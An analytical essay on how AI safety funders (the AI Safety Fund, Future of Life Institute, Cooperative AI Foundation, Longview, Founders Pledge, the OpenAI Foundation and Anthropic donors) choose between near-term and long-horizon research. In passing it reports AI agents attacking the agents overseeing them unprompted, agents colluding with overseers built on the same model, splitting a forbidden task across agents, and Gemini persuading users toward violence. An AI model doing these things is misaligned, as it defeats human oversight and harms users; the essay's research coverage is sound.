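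The fund doesn't seem to have announced any grants since. In late August 2026, its page still described two rounds, and in September the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no grant announcement after December 2025. The Forum may have made grants without announcing them, or may still be choosing what to fund. It hasn't published a list of the bottlenecks it means. But a focus on narrow, urgent bottlenecks leaves even less room for slow research than the earlier calls did, because an open question about how groups of AI agents behave is hard to describe as narrow or urgent.

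### The case for short projects

The fund's focus makes sense for a donor who doesn't know when powerful AI will arrive, because research that takes only a year will probably be finished in time. A test can also stay useful longer than any one of its results, because developers can rerun it on each new model until the questions become too easy.

Short projects are also easier to judge. After a year, the fund can check whether a benchmark exists, whether experts agree with its answers and whether anyone uses it. A funder paying for a theory of agency might have to wait a decade to judge its results as well.

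Close ties to developers are especially useful for this kind of research. The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers can't usually turn these off, so the researchers probably needed the companies' cooperation. A mathematician working on the theory of concepts needs that cooperation much less.

### Do the companies' interests shorten the horizon?

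A critic could argue that the companies are paying for research they need anyway. Every member of the Forum signed commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. In these frameworks, companies typically specify which dangerous abilities would require them to add safeguards or hold back a model. To apply its framework, a company has to measure those abilities, especially in biology and cybersecurity, and the fund has paid for many such measurements. Theoretical work that might not be ready until 2035 would be of little help to a company deciding whether to release a model next month.

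Nemesys Insights, which has received grants from the fund, also tested Amazon's Nova Premier model against the threshold for biological threats in Amazon's framework. It gave the model 120 prompts, and three experts independently scored each answer. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nemesys concluded the model had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold. Amazon belongs to the Forum but isn't among the fund's listed backers, and nothing suggests that the fund paid for this test. The example supports part of the criticism, since the fund is building up expertise that companies use in their own decisions. It also shows that such work can produce findings a company might prefer not to publish.

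The deployed-model rule only partly fits the criticism. If companies mainly wanted help with release decisions, they would want outsiders to test models before release, which the rule excludes. A project on a deployed model helps with the next release decision only if it produces a test that companies can reuse. But the rule keeps grantees away from models that companies use only internally, which may suit companies that prefer to keep that work private.

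The fund tried to protect its independence by promising in its second-round calls that criticism of its backers wouldn't disqualify a proposal. Meridian was in charge when the fund adopted the deployed-model rule and the one-year limit, so the Forum's later control can't explain either restriction, although company experts were meant to advise the fund from the start.

Tallinn's support is another reason to doubt the simplest version of the criticism. He also funds agent foundations research and efforts to restrict AI development, so he has no obvious wish to limit research to what companies find convenient. Perhaps he thought good tests were worth having, whoever else benefited. A $12 million fund also can't support many long programmes, and people who expect advanced AI soon might have written the same rules without any company's involvement. The companies and their employees also give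 money elsewhere, so this fund is weak evidence of their general appetite for slow research.

The fund's grants and rules match what developers can use, but they can't show why the fund chose them. The rejected proposals would be better evidence. If the fund turned down strong one-year projects that might have embarrassed its backers, that would point to self-interest more clearly than the absence of theory does, because a preference for quick results can't explain it. The next grants may also help, because the Forum's board now represents only AI companies, and they have less reason to want near-term work on whether they set their danger thresholds too high.

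## The Future of Life Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Future of Life Institute has promised some doctoral students five years of funding, compared with a maximum of one year from the AI Safety Fund and three from Schmidt Sciences. The Cooperative AI Foundation has made its long-term commitment to a subject rather than to individual researchers. Since 2021 it has funded research on how AI systems interact, which at first mostly involved games and simulations.

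### The Vitalik Buterin fellowships

Buterin's 2021 gift to the institute pays for the fellowships that carry his name. The developers of a cryptocurrency called shiba inu had given him a large amount of it, and he used part of that to support the fellowships, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Thanks Shiba Inu Community as Grant Program Begins* (2022). Part of his gift now serves as an endowment, and he has no say in the institute's decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. An endowment suits fellowships like these because the institute can promise a student a salary for 2030 without first finding a donor to pay it.

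The Future of Life Institute's Technical PhD Fellowships fund students who plan to work on AI existential safety, including current students who would otherwise have no funding for it. The fellowships cover tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and provide $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. Fellows at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada also get $40,000 a year for living costs over the five years. The published terms include no yearly review.

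The Future of Life Institute pays its postdoctoral fellows $80,000 a year for up to three years, and renews the award annually if their progress reports are satisfactory. Fellows can work in any country but need a mentor, typically a professor, who promises in writing to support their research, according to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute*.

The institute counts two kinds of work as existential safety research. The first is analysis of how AI is most likely to cause an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently and drastically limits humanity's future) and what research would make that less likely. The second is technical research that could, if successful, help reduce the risk to an extremely low level. The institute's examples include benchmarks, cybersecurity and mathematical formalisms for analysing advanced AI, so both experimentalists and agent foundations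 researchers could qualify. Work on preventing self-driving cars from crashing doesn't count unless it is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

This definition requires research to be highly valuable if it succeeds, but doesn't limit how long it can take to pay off. A student could propose an attack on this year's chatbots or a theory intended for use in 2040.

### Recruitment since 2022

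*FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced the first fellows. Nearly 100 people had applied, and a panel of 25 academics chose nine. One was Nisan Stiennon, a postdoctoral researcher in agent foundations at the University of California, Berkeley. The offer of up to three years' salary was unusual in agent foundations, where the Long-Term Future Fund mostly paid for a year or less.

Later classes were much smaller. The table shows how many fellows are listed on the Future of Life Institute's doctoral page and on its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page.

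| Class | Doctoral fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | **4** |

The programme has stopped recruiting. Its last calls closed in November 2025 for doctoral students and January 2026 for postdocs, and the institute lists no class of 2026 so far. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, the institute won't accept applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme's direction, and it has no date for reopening. The pause also covers its doctoral fellowships in US–China AI governance.

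Lack of money seems unlikely to be the reason. The institute gave $26.7 million in grants in 2025 and spent $46.2 million in all, up from about $17 million in 2024. Fifteen full stipends would cost $600,000 a year before tuition, or about 2% of the 2025 grants.

Shorter timelines could explain the pause, but the institute hasn't said so. The page announcing the pause still includes an argument that AI safety research may take decades, so it is prudent to start now. That passage also contains an objection to impeding AI development, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's current campaigning. The passage is therefore probably years old and poor evidence of the institute's views in 2026.

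### What became of the 2022 class

At least three of the eight doctoral fellows from 2022 have gone to AI companies. Johannes Treutlein has worked at Anthropic since 2024, testing alignment methods for weaknesses (MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*). Erik Jenner joined Google DeepMind's safety team in February 2025 (MATS's *Erik Jenner*). Alexander Pan says he works on safety at xAI while finishing his doctorate (Pan). Anthropic has also named an Erik Jones on its safeguards research team, but he may not be the fellow of the same name.

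Others stayed in universities. Zhijing Jin is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where her lab studies language models. Stephen Casper is an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. He previously completed a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a research residency at UK AISI. Usman Anwar was still a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge in 2024, according to the ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*.

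The institute chose these students a few months before ChatGPT came out, and several later changed subject. Anwar planned to study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but by 2024 he was studying how language models learn from examples in a prompt. Jenner began with principled ways of aligning very powerful AI. At Google DeepMind he has worked on monitoring models' written reasoning and on *AI control*, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. A five-year grant for a fixed project might have tied the students to their original plans. Because the fellowships fund people, students can change topics as the technology changes, so their research is less likely to become obsolete than the length of the fellowships suggests.

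The institute now discourages fellows from joining most leading AI companies. It believes a fellow does net harm to humanity by moving to a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation. To accept a fellowship, people must agree to give half their gross pay to charity if they join such a company within two years of finishing. The institute lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. The 2022 announcement didn't include this requirement, so the requirement may not bind Treutlein, Jenner or Pan.

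The pledge is meant to keep researchers free of financial conflicts of interest, and it gives the institute some influence over what they do after their funding ends. It may also delay the practical benefits of their research, because someone inside a company can turn a finding into a safeguard much sooner than a professor who has to persuade the company from outside. The institute would presumably answer that the same person would also help the company in the race to develop AI, and that governments need experts who don't depend on AI developers. Casper's route into public policy is an example of the career the institute seems to want for researchers.

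### A doctorate against the clock

A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would finish in 2031, and a postdoctoral researcher who starts a three-year fellowship then would finish in 2029. If the institute reopens its paused applications in autumn 2027, the next doctoral students would start in 2028 and finish in 2033.

Some fellows have been quicker. Casper was in his last semester when he gave the talk *Making Robust AI Safeguards Run Deep* in April 2026, less than four years after the institute announced his award. Treutlein was at Anthropic within about two years of his award, and Pan started work before graduating.

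Fellows can also produce research that is useful to developers long before graduating. In June 2023, within a year of the announcement, Casper and colleagues published a method for finding harmful outputs from a language model without specifying in advance what to look for. That July he, Anwar and another fellow, Xin Cynthia Chen, co-wrote a survey of the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements.

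A simple model shows how much timelines matter. Suppose a fellow writes one useful paper a year, five during the doctorate and thirty afterwards, and that a paper counts only if powerful AI hasn't arrived by the end of that year. If the chance of arrival is $h$ each year, the expected number of doctoral papers that count is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{5}(1-h)^t,$$

and for the later career the sum runs from year 6 to year 35.

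| Yearly chance that powerful AI arrives | Doctoral papers in time | Later papers in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 of 5 | 11.5 of 30 |
| 15% | 3.2 of 5 | 2.5 of 30 |

Tripling the yearly chance from 5% to 15% reduces the number of doctoral papers the donor can expect by about a quarter, and the number of later papers by almost four-fifths. The share of expected papers that come after the degree falls from nearly three-quarters to less than half.

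So a donor with short timelines can still fund doctoral students, but ought to choose them differently. The student who will write something useful in the next two years becomes more attractive than the one who might be brilliant at forty. (The model treats all papers as equally valuable. If researchers do their best work late, short timelines hurt the case for fellowships more than the table suggests.)

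### How safe systems can fail together

The Cooperative AI Foundation's work depends on the claim that several AI systems can each be safe alone and still cause harm together. Developers usually test one system at a time, with the rest of the world held fixed, but once many systems are in use, each has to respond to what the others do.

Suppose ten cautious investors each use a trading agent. Agent 1 sells if the price has fallen by 1%, agent 2 if it has fallen by 2%, and so on up to agent 10. Each sale takes another 1.5 percentage points off the original price. Bad news lowers the price by 1%. Agent 1 sells, which brings the fall to 2.5%, so agent 2 sells. At 4% agents 3 and 4 sell, at 7% the next three sell, and at 11.5% the last three sell. The price ends up 16% lower because of news that justified a 1% fall.

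If each sale moved the price by only half a point, agent 1 would sell, the fall would reach 1.5% and the selling would stop. The agents follow the same rules in both cases, so a developer who tested any one of them alone could not predict the outcome.

Cascades are only one way this can happen. Two shops' pricing agents, each told to maximise profit, might learn not to undercut each other, leaving customers worse off even though both agents followed their instructions. Two agents bargaining for their users might both hold out for better terms until they lose a deal that would have helped everyone.

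The foundation's 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together, as when two cars swerve the same way to avoid each other. In conflict, the agents' goals differ and they fail to reach a compromise. In collusion, the agents cooperate at other people's expense.

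The report also covers seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures. The examples in the table are invented.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A buyer's agent can't check the seller's claims, so it turns down a fair offer |
| Network effects | Thousands of agents repeat one agent's mistake |
| Selection pressures | Businesses keep whichever agents bargain most ruthlessly |
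| Destabilising dynamics | Trading agents react to one another's sales until the price collapses |
| Commitment and trust | Two agents can't make believable promises, so both prepare for a fight |
| Emergent agency | A group of agents pursues a goal that none of them has alone |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker divides a forbidden task among agents that each see a harmless part |

Some of the report's case studies give the categories an empirical basis. In one, driving agents fail to coordinate because they haven't trained together. In another, falsehoods and bias spread as AI systems pass information along a network. In a third, AI agents attack the agents overseeing them without being prompted to. These demonstrations show that such failures are possible, but they are weak evidence of how often they would happen in ordinary use.

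### What the Cooperative AI Foundation pays for

The foundation was announced in May 2021 with the $15 million from Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Its prospective trustees included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic (Cooperative AI Foundation), so some people close to AI development already took cooperative AI seriously.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's mission is to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for everyone's benefit. It accepts that curiosity often drives great research and that it is hard to predict which directions will matter most (Cooperative AI Foundation). But it thinks some directions are more promising than others because of their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Together, these views are a reason to choose a field, fund it broadly, and let researchers choose many of the questions.

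The Cooperative AI Foundation's first listed grant was $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University for 2021 to 2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation). The grant helped him set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which studies the decision theory and game theory that cooperation between advanced AI systems might require. At roughly $125,000 a year, it can't have paid for many people, but it lasted longer than any award from Schmidt Sciences.

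One result from Conitzer's group concerns the *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Earlier theorists had shown that programs can escape the dilemma if they can read each other's code. Companies are unlikely to allow that, so Conitzer, Caspar Oesterheld, Treutlein and two colleagues gave each program only a single number measuring how different the two programs are.

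A program that cooperates only when this number, which measures how much two programs differ, is small will cooperate with a copy of itself. If its owner altered it to betray the copy, the difference would grow and the copy would stop cooperating, so the owner wouldn't benefit. The researchers proved in 2023 that the single number allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. They also trained simple machine-learning systems to cooperate in this way.

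The result probably matters more now than it did then, because many AI agents run on the same few models and are near-copies of each other. But that similarity could also help an agent collude with an overseer built on the same model.

Oesterheld and Treutlein both held Buterin fellowships, so the institute and the foundation sometimes supported the same small circle of researchers.

Eugene Vinitsky later received a smaller, shorter grant of $150,974 for 2024 to 2025 for a project called *Quick and Safe Adaptation to New Teams* (Cooperative AI Foundation). A system that has practised with one set of partners can fail badly with another, because each group develops its own habits. For instance, a warehouse robot may have learned that its usual partners always give way at a crossing, which new partners might not do. Vinitsky's subject is closer to practical use than Conitzer's, since companies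 already want machines that can work with unfamiliar partners.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also supports doctoral students. According to its *Fellows' Spotlight*, one fellow, Niklas Lauffer, recently completed a doctorate at Berkeley and is joining Google DeepMind as a research scientist. The Future of Life Institute tries to discourage its own fellows from making that move.

### Has the subject become near-term?

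In 2021, a donor could reasonably have called multi-agent safety long-horizon research, because most AI systems only answered questions or performed narrow tasks. Researchers who wanted to study how agents cooperate usually had to build them for a game. Companies now sell agents that browse the web, write code and make purchases, and these agents increasingly interact with one another.

Other funders have followed. The foundation's 2026 call, with partners including Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency, is worth up to $10m, or two-thirds of Macroscopic's original commitment. It opens with the question of how to ensure safety "in a world with millions of interacting agents", according to the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The AI Safety Fund has also paid for two multi-agent projects.

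Researchers can now run the experiments cheaply too. The Future of Life Institute lists a 2024 study by Jin's group among its fellows' results. In that study, language models shared a fishery or a similar resource that would collapse if they took too much, and all but the most capable models failed to sustain it. In a 2025 study from the same laboratory, models trained to reason at length became free-riders, leaving others to contribute to a common good. Anyone about to deploy such models as a team could use that finding immediately.

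Progress is still slow in parts of the field. Researchers can measure how today's models share a fishery, but they can't yet test whether two systems far more capable than people would honour an agreement. Emergent agency is hard to define, and a good definition might take as long as any problem in agent foundations. The spread of agents seems to have brought near-term questions into the field without answering the old ones.

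The foundation's supporters can still claim some credit for its early start, because training a researcher takes about five years, while demand for a subject can grow in two. A new doctoral graduate in multi-agent learning in 2026 had to begin in about 2021, before most funders cared about the subject. Funders who arrived only in 2026 could pay for experiments immediately but would have to compete for the few people able to design them.

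The foundation's success in picking a subject is only one case, and it may not show foresight. If donors backed ten obscure subjects in 2021 and one became urgent, that choice would look prescient to anyone who forgot the other nine. A fair test would need a list of all the fields that philanthropists tried to start early. Some of the early work may also have been premature. Findings from agents trained from scratch to play games may not apply to language models trained on internet text, so a funder who waited until 2024 might have got more from each dollar spent on experiments. The game theory has remained more relevant because Conitzer's proof doesn't depend on how the agents are built.

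### Would it have happened anyway?

It is hard to show that either programme changed anything. The institute picked nine people from nearly 100 applicants, and several were already at leading universities with well-known advisers, where people tend to do well. If Jenner would have done the same doctorate and taken the same job without the fellowship, his career isn't evidence that the fellowship worked.

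Jenner was also an Open Philanthropy AI Fellow, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jenner*, and so was Anwar. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, says that it and the institute split the cost of shared fellows equally. If the institute had turned these two down, Open Philanthropy, the larger funder, might have paid the full cost.

The cost of each additional safety researcher depends heavily on how much a fellowship changes students' career choices. Suppose a fellowship costs $300,000 including tuition. If it raises the chance that a student goes into safety research from 40% to 90%, the institute pays $600,000 for each additional researcher. If it raises the chance from 80% to 90%, the institute pays $3 million. Seeing fifteen fellows build successful careers would do little to show which of these amounts the institute had paid.

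The institute partly addresses this by limiting eligibility among current students to those who would otherwise lack funding for this work, which ought to screen out some who don't need the money. A student with independent funding can also choose a subject that an adviser's grants wouldn't cover. When two funders split a cost, the one that saves money can support somebody else, so Jenner's half-fellowship may have indirectly funded another student whom nobody connects with the institute.

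The institute could test whether its fellowships draw people into AI safety by tracking the applicants it nearly chose. If most of them also went into the field, the fellowships probably made little difference. If many went into other fields, that would be some evidence that the fellowships worked, though with so few fellows, only a large difference between the two groups would be convincing.

The Cooperative AI Foundation would find such a comparison harder, because there is only one field and no near-miss to compare it with. Conitzer was an established game theorist before the foundation existed and might have worked on cooperation between AI systems anyway. Companies would still have built agents, and the resulting problems would have attracted other funders. The foundation's strongest argument is that it funded this work several years before the 2026 call. To show that the head start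 mattered, it would need examples of developers or researchers using its early results to prevent a failure they would otherwise have missed.

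## Newer donors

Several donors have entered AI safety or grown quickly since 2024, and much of the new money comes from the rising value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, started its programme on AI risks in 2026 and within months was preparing grants worth almost nine times the Cooperative AI Foundation's original $15 million. The grants these newer donors have described so far mostly pay for near-term work.

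### Longview Philanthropy

Longview Philanthropy directed more than $50 million to over 50 projects in 2025, including some on nuclear weapons. Wealthy clients decide whether to follow its recommendations, while its own staff choose the grants from its pooled funds.

One of those funds, the Emerging Challenges Fund, took donations of any size. In 2025 it collected $1.5 million from 2,171 donors and made six grants, for AI policy in the United States and Europe, discussions between the United States and China about AI and arms control, and research on what AI systems can do. Most of this work could be useful within a year or two. Longview set the fund up in 2022 to support "effective, legible work", which probably favours short-horizon research. It takes much longer to explain to someone giving $200 why a charity would fund a mathematical theory of agents than why it would test whether a chatbot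 helps people make viruses.

According to *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview Philanthropy is closing the fund, which has granted more than $3.5 million, because it thinks it is better at advising major donors. The last grants will come from donations received by 30 September 2026.

Some private funds serve people giving more than $100,000. The largest one focused on AI safety is the Frontier AI Fund, which supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The Longterm Wiki lists a total of $11.1 million for these grants, an average of about $617,000 per organisation, but its summary is machine-written and Longview hasn't published the total.

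Longview's claim that private reporting lets it take more risks is plausible. If eight out of ten grants from a public fund fail, its managers have to explain the failures to thousands of people, some of whom expected something safer, whereas a private fund's managers answer to a few donors who knew the odds. But outsiders can't check whether Longview has used this freedom, or whether any of the projects are slow as well as risky. Longview says the fund is for urgent opportunities, new organisations and expanding good existing ones, none of which particularly suggests a ten-year theory project.

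Longview's Digital Sentience Fund has a clearer interest in the distant future. It supports research on whether AI systems could be conscious and how people should treat them if so, a separate question from how to stop AI causing harm. A 2026 call offered up to $2 million per project and research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year, according to the listing *Longview Digital Minds*. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and finding one could take decades, but a company could adopt a policy as soon as next year on how its chatbot talks about its feelings.

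This mix of time horizons led to an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. A donor who endorsed the Frontier AI Fund doubted that the Digital Sentience Fund would do much good. He wanted researchers to start from the minds that might fill the far future and work backwards to what people should do now. He feared that recruiting researchers broadly would mostly attract people interested in the welfare of today's systems, and that nobody could later steer them towards questions about far-future minds.

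The fund's manager replied that the long-run future was his goal too. He thinks the kinds of digital minds people create will largely depend on a political decision, so the best preparation is to build a respected research community and good relations with the people who will influence that decision. This requires taking questions about near-future systems seriously. The two largely agreed about the goal but disagreed about whether work on current AI advances it, a disagreement that is also common in safety research.

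### Founders Pledge

Entrepreneurs who join the charity Founders Pledge promise to donate part of what they make from selling their companies. Its researchers look for grants that its members and its own funds could make. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totalling $1.16 million. Members gave $200,000 of this directly, and the charity's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave the rest.

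| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Likely payoff lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Testing whether AI models manipulate people | Months |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month task force on the same problem | Months |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results | Months |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions | Months to a year or two |
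| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordinating about 130 organisations | Until the next major model release |

The first three are meant to help regulators test AI models. The European Union's AI Office was due to gain binding enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and Founders Pledge thought the office lacked the capacity to assess manipulation. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, a quicker payoff than most safety research is likely to have.

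In many evaluations, two teams can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores because neither recorded its testing conditions. The EvalEval coalition is working on this problem and has created a standard format for results, which CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, has adopted.

Founders Pledge justifies the last two grants as ways to make institutions last. Britain spent years building its AI Security Institute, and a government that lost interest could dismantle it quickly. Founders Pledge argues that defending the institute now would cost much less than rebuilding it later. If this works, the institute could still be useful in 2040, but the wait for benefits is short because it already tests models. Donors could support the grant whether they expect powerful AI in 2028 or 2045.

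None of the five pays for theory. Founders Pledge plans to publish its longer-term thinking later, so its next grants may be different.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It then promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand AI's risks, but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026, the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, set a nearer target in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* of at least $1 billion over the following year, divided among life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes.

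Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he wrote that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The grants also cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so research on the safety of AI models will get only part of the money. The Foundation chose these areas because they combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, but that the Foundation now sees this as only one part of what is needed.

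Zaremba promised to publish the grants soon. On 1 October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to his essay as the latest news on the programme, and no list of recipients seems to have appeared. Until one does, the programme's stated priorities are the main evidence of its research horizon.

Those priorities leave some room for slower work. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, lists "foundational safety research" among the work the model safety programme will fund, along with independent testing, industry standards and AI control. Staff investigate possible grants and recommend them to the board. Paul Christiano joined the board in September. He founded the Alignment Research Center, one of the mathematical groups the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2024. He can judge theoretical proposals better than most foundation trustees,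 but he can vote only on those the staff recommend. The Foundation also describes foundational research as work that helps people avoid safety problems or catch them early, and such work needn't be slow.

Its record before this expansion is short. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on *superalignment*, the problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. The Berkeley grant is the closest of these to long-horizon research. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits to spend on community services, arts and journalism.

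OpenAI the company has made a clearer case for theory than its Foundation has. The company gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the fund led by UK AISI that Schmidt Sciences also supports. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but that outsiders are at no disadvantage in many kinds of conceptual work. It also considers the possibility that advanced AI will depend on breakthroughs that make today's safety methods much less useful. In that case, the world would need research that didn't rely on them.

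This is close to the argument that agent foundations researchers make for their own work, and OpenAI backed it with $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund. The fund supports subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, with grants typically between £50,000 and £1 million. UK AISI chooses the projects, and OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the selection. But the gift is under 6% of what the Foundation was preparing to spend on resilience, and theorists will get only part of it because the Alignment Project also funds experiments.

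### Anthropic's founders and staff

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that this would be worth $37.8 billion if each owned about 1.8% of the company and it went public at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The promise does not bind the founders to any particular recipient or date.

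Many Anthropic employees have also committed to give to charity. At one time they could reportedly pledge up to half of their shares, and Anthropic would add three shares for each one pledged. If an employee with 1,000 shares pledged 500, charities would receive 2,000. It isn't clear how many employees took this offer.

Money promised to charity can take years to reach one. It often goes first into a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a charity that lets donors take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. Donors usually can't take the money back, but American law sets no deadline for the fund to pay it out. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich complains that wealth advisers are marketing these accounts to Anthropic employees, and that the money typically sits idle for a long time. Alexander Berger, Coefficient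 Giving's chief executive, is less worried. He thinks donor-advised funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, compared with 5% for a typical private foundation. Reich accepts that industry averages are around 15% to 20%, but points out that some accounts can still pay out nothing for decades.

The table separates the stages for the two largest sources of new AI wealth.

| Stage | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's founders and staff |
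|---|---|---|
| Promised, for all causes | $25 billion | About $38 billion from the founders, plus employees' shares |
| Set aside or in preparation | More than $130 million for AI resilience | An unknown amount in donor-advised funds |
| Known grants for AI safety research | At least $1.95 million, in 2024 | No published total |

Some Anthropic money may already reach researchers through advisers. Cari Tuna told Stanford's philanthropy centre, PACS, that Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Moskovitz. That figure covers all of Coefficient's causes, including global health.

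Most of the giving that can be traced to Anthropic is political. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. Its employees have given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, according to Transformer. These donations could produce results at the next election or in the next legislative session.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained why he is giving his money away, but his published reasons offer little guidance on research, since someone could hold them and spend everything on malaria nets. He fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026). NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that he also criticises wealthy people in technology who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, an attitude he calls cynical and nihilistic.

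Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, has argued for approaches that help AI companies reduce more risks without slowing down. If he applied this view to donations, it would favour practical tools over theory. But he was discussing Anthropic's safety policy, and other Anthropic employees may disagree with him.

### Will new wealth widen the range of bets?

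*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimates that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger puts the figure at perhaps $400 billion and thinks donors might plausibly spend 10% of it, or $40 billion, a year. Reich points out that wealthy people have historically given away only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. On $400 billion, that would be $4 billion to $6 billion.

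Much of this will go to other causes. A campaign against factory farming, whose organisers also held dinners at AI companies, raised $2.3 million, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, Berger expects historically large increases in the speed and scale of giving to AI safety. With more money, funders can support projects they would previously have turned down.

More donors could also mean more independent judges. Suppose ten new donors each have a 10% chance of deciding to fund a particular theory project. If $n$ of them judge it independently and the rest copy them, the chance that at least one funds it is $1 - 0.9^n$.

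| How the ten donors decide | Independent judgements | Chance that someone funds the project |
|---|---|---|
| All decide alone | 10 | 65% |
| Five follow one adviser, five decide alone | 6 | 47% |
| All follow one adviser | 1 | 10% |

Berger expects new donors to defer to organisations like his "well under 50 percent" of the time, partly because the OpenAI Foundation controls about half the money and won't defer to Coefficient. If he is right, the new donors would fall between the first two rows, and the project would have a much better chance than with a single funder.

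But donors who make their decisions independently can still think alike. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, before he joined Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation hired the head of its disease programme from Coefficient. Open Philanthropy gave Longview almost $16 million in general support in October 2024, so a donor who asks Longview for a second opinion is consulting an organisation that Coefficient helped fund. (Transformer, which reports on these connections, also gets most of its funding from Coefficient.) These connections make it more likely that the same arguments and the same researchers' reputations will influence all of these funders, though they don't mean that Coefficient chooses Longview's grants.

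Short timelines could narrow the range further. Reich observes that people who expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years have a strong reason to give now, since charities may need less money afterwards. Donors who hurry for this reason would also tend to prefer research that finishes soon. Many Anthropic employees probably have short timelines, given what their chief executive has written about the pace of AI, but they may not all agree about which research is worth doing.

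Donors who own shares in an AI company may also avoid groups that want to stop it. Transformer considers PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute unlikely to receive much Anthropic money. The evaluation group METR itself refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Such groups could still benefit indirectly if Anthropic's employees paid for most alignment research, because donors with no ties to the industry could then spend more on METR and on campaigns for a pause.

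Some new donors have separate sources of wealth. Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations, has promised $500 million over five years, according to *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026). Its first grants included $500,000 each for twelve organisations and $3 million for a project on AI and civic life. These grants widen the range of subjects funded, but little of the money seems to be for technical safety research.

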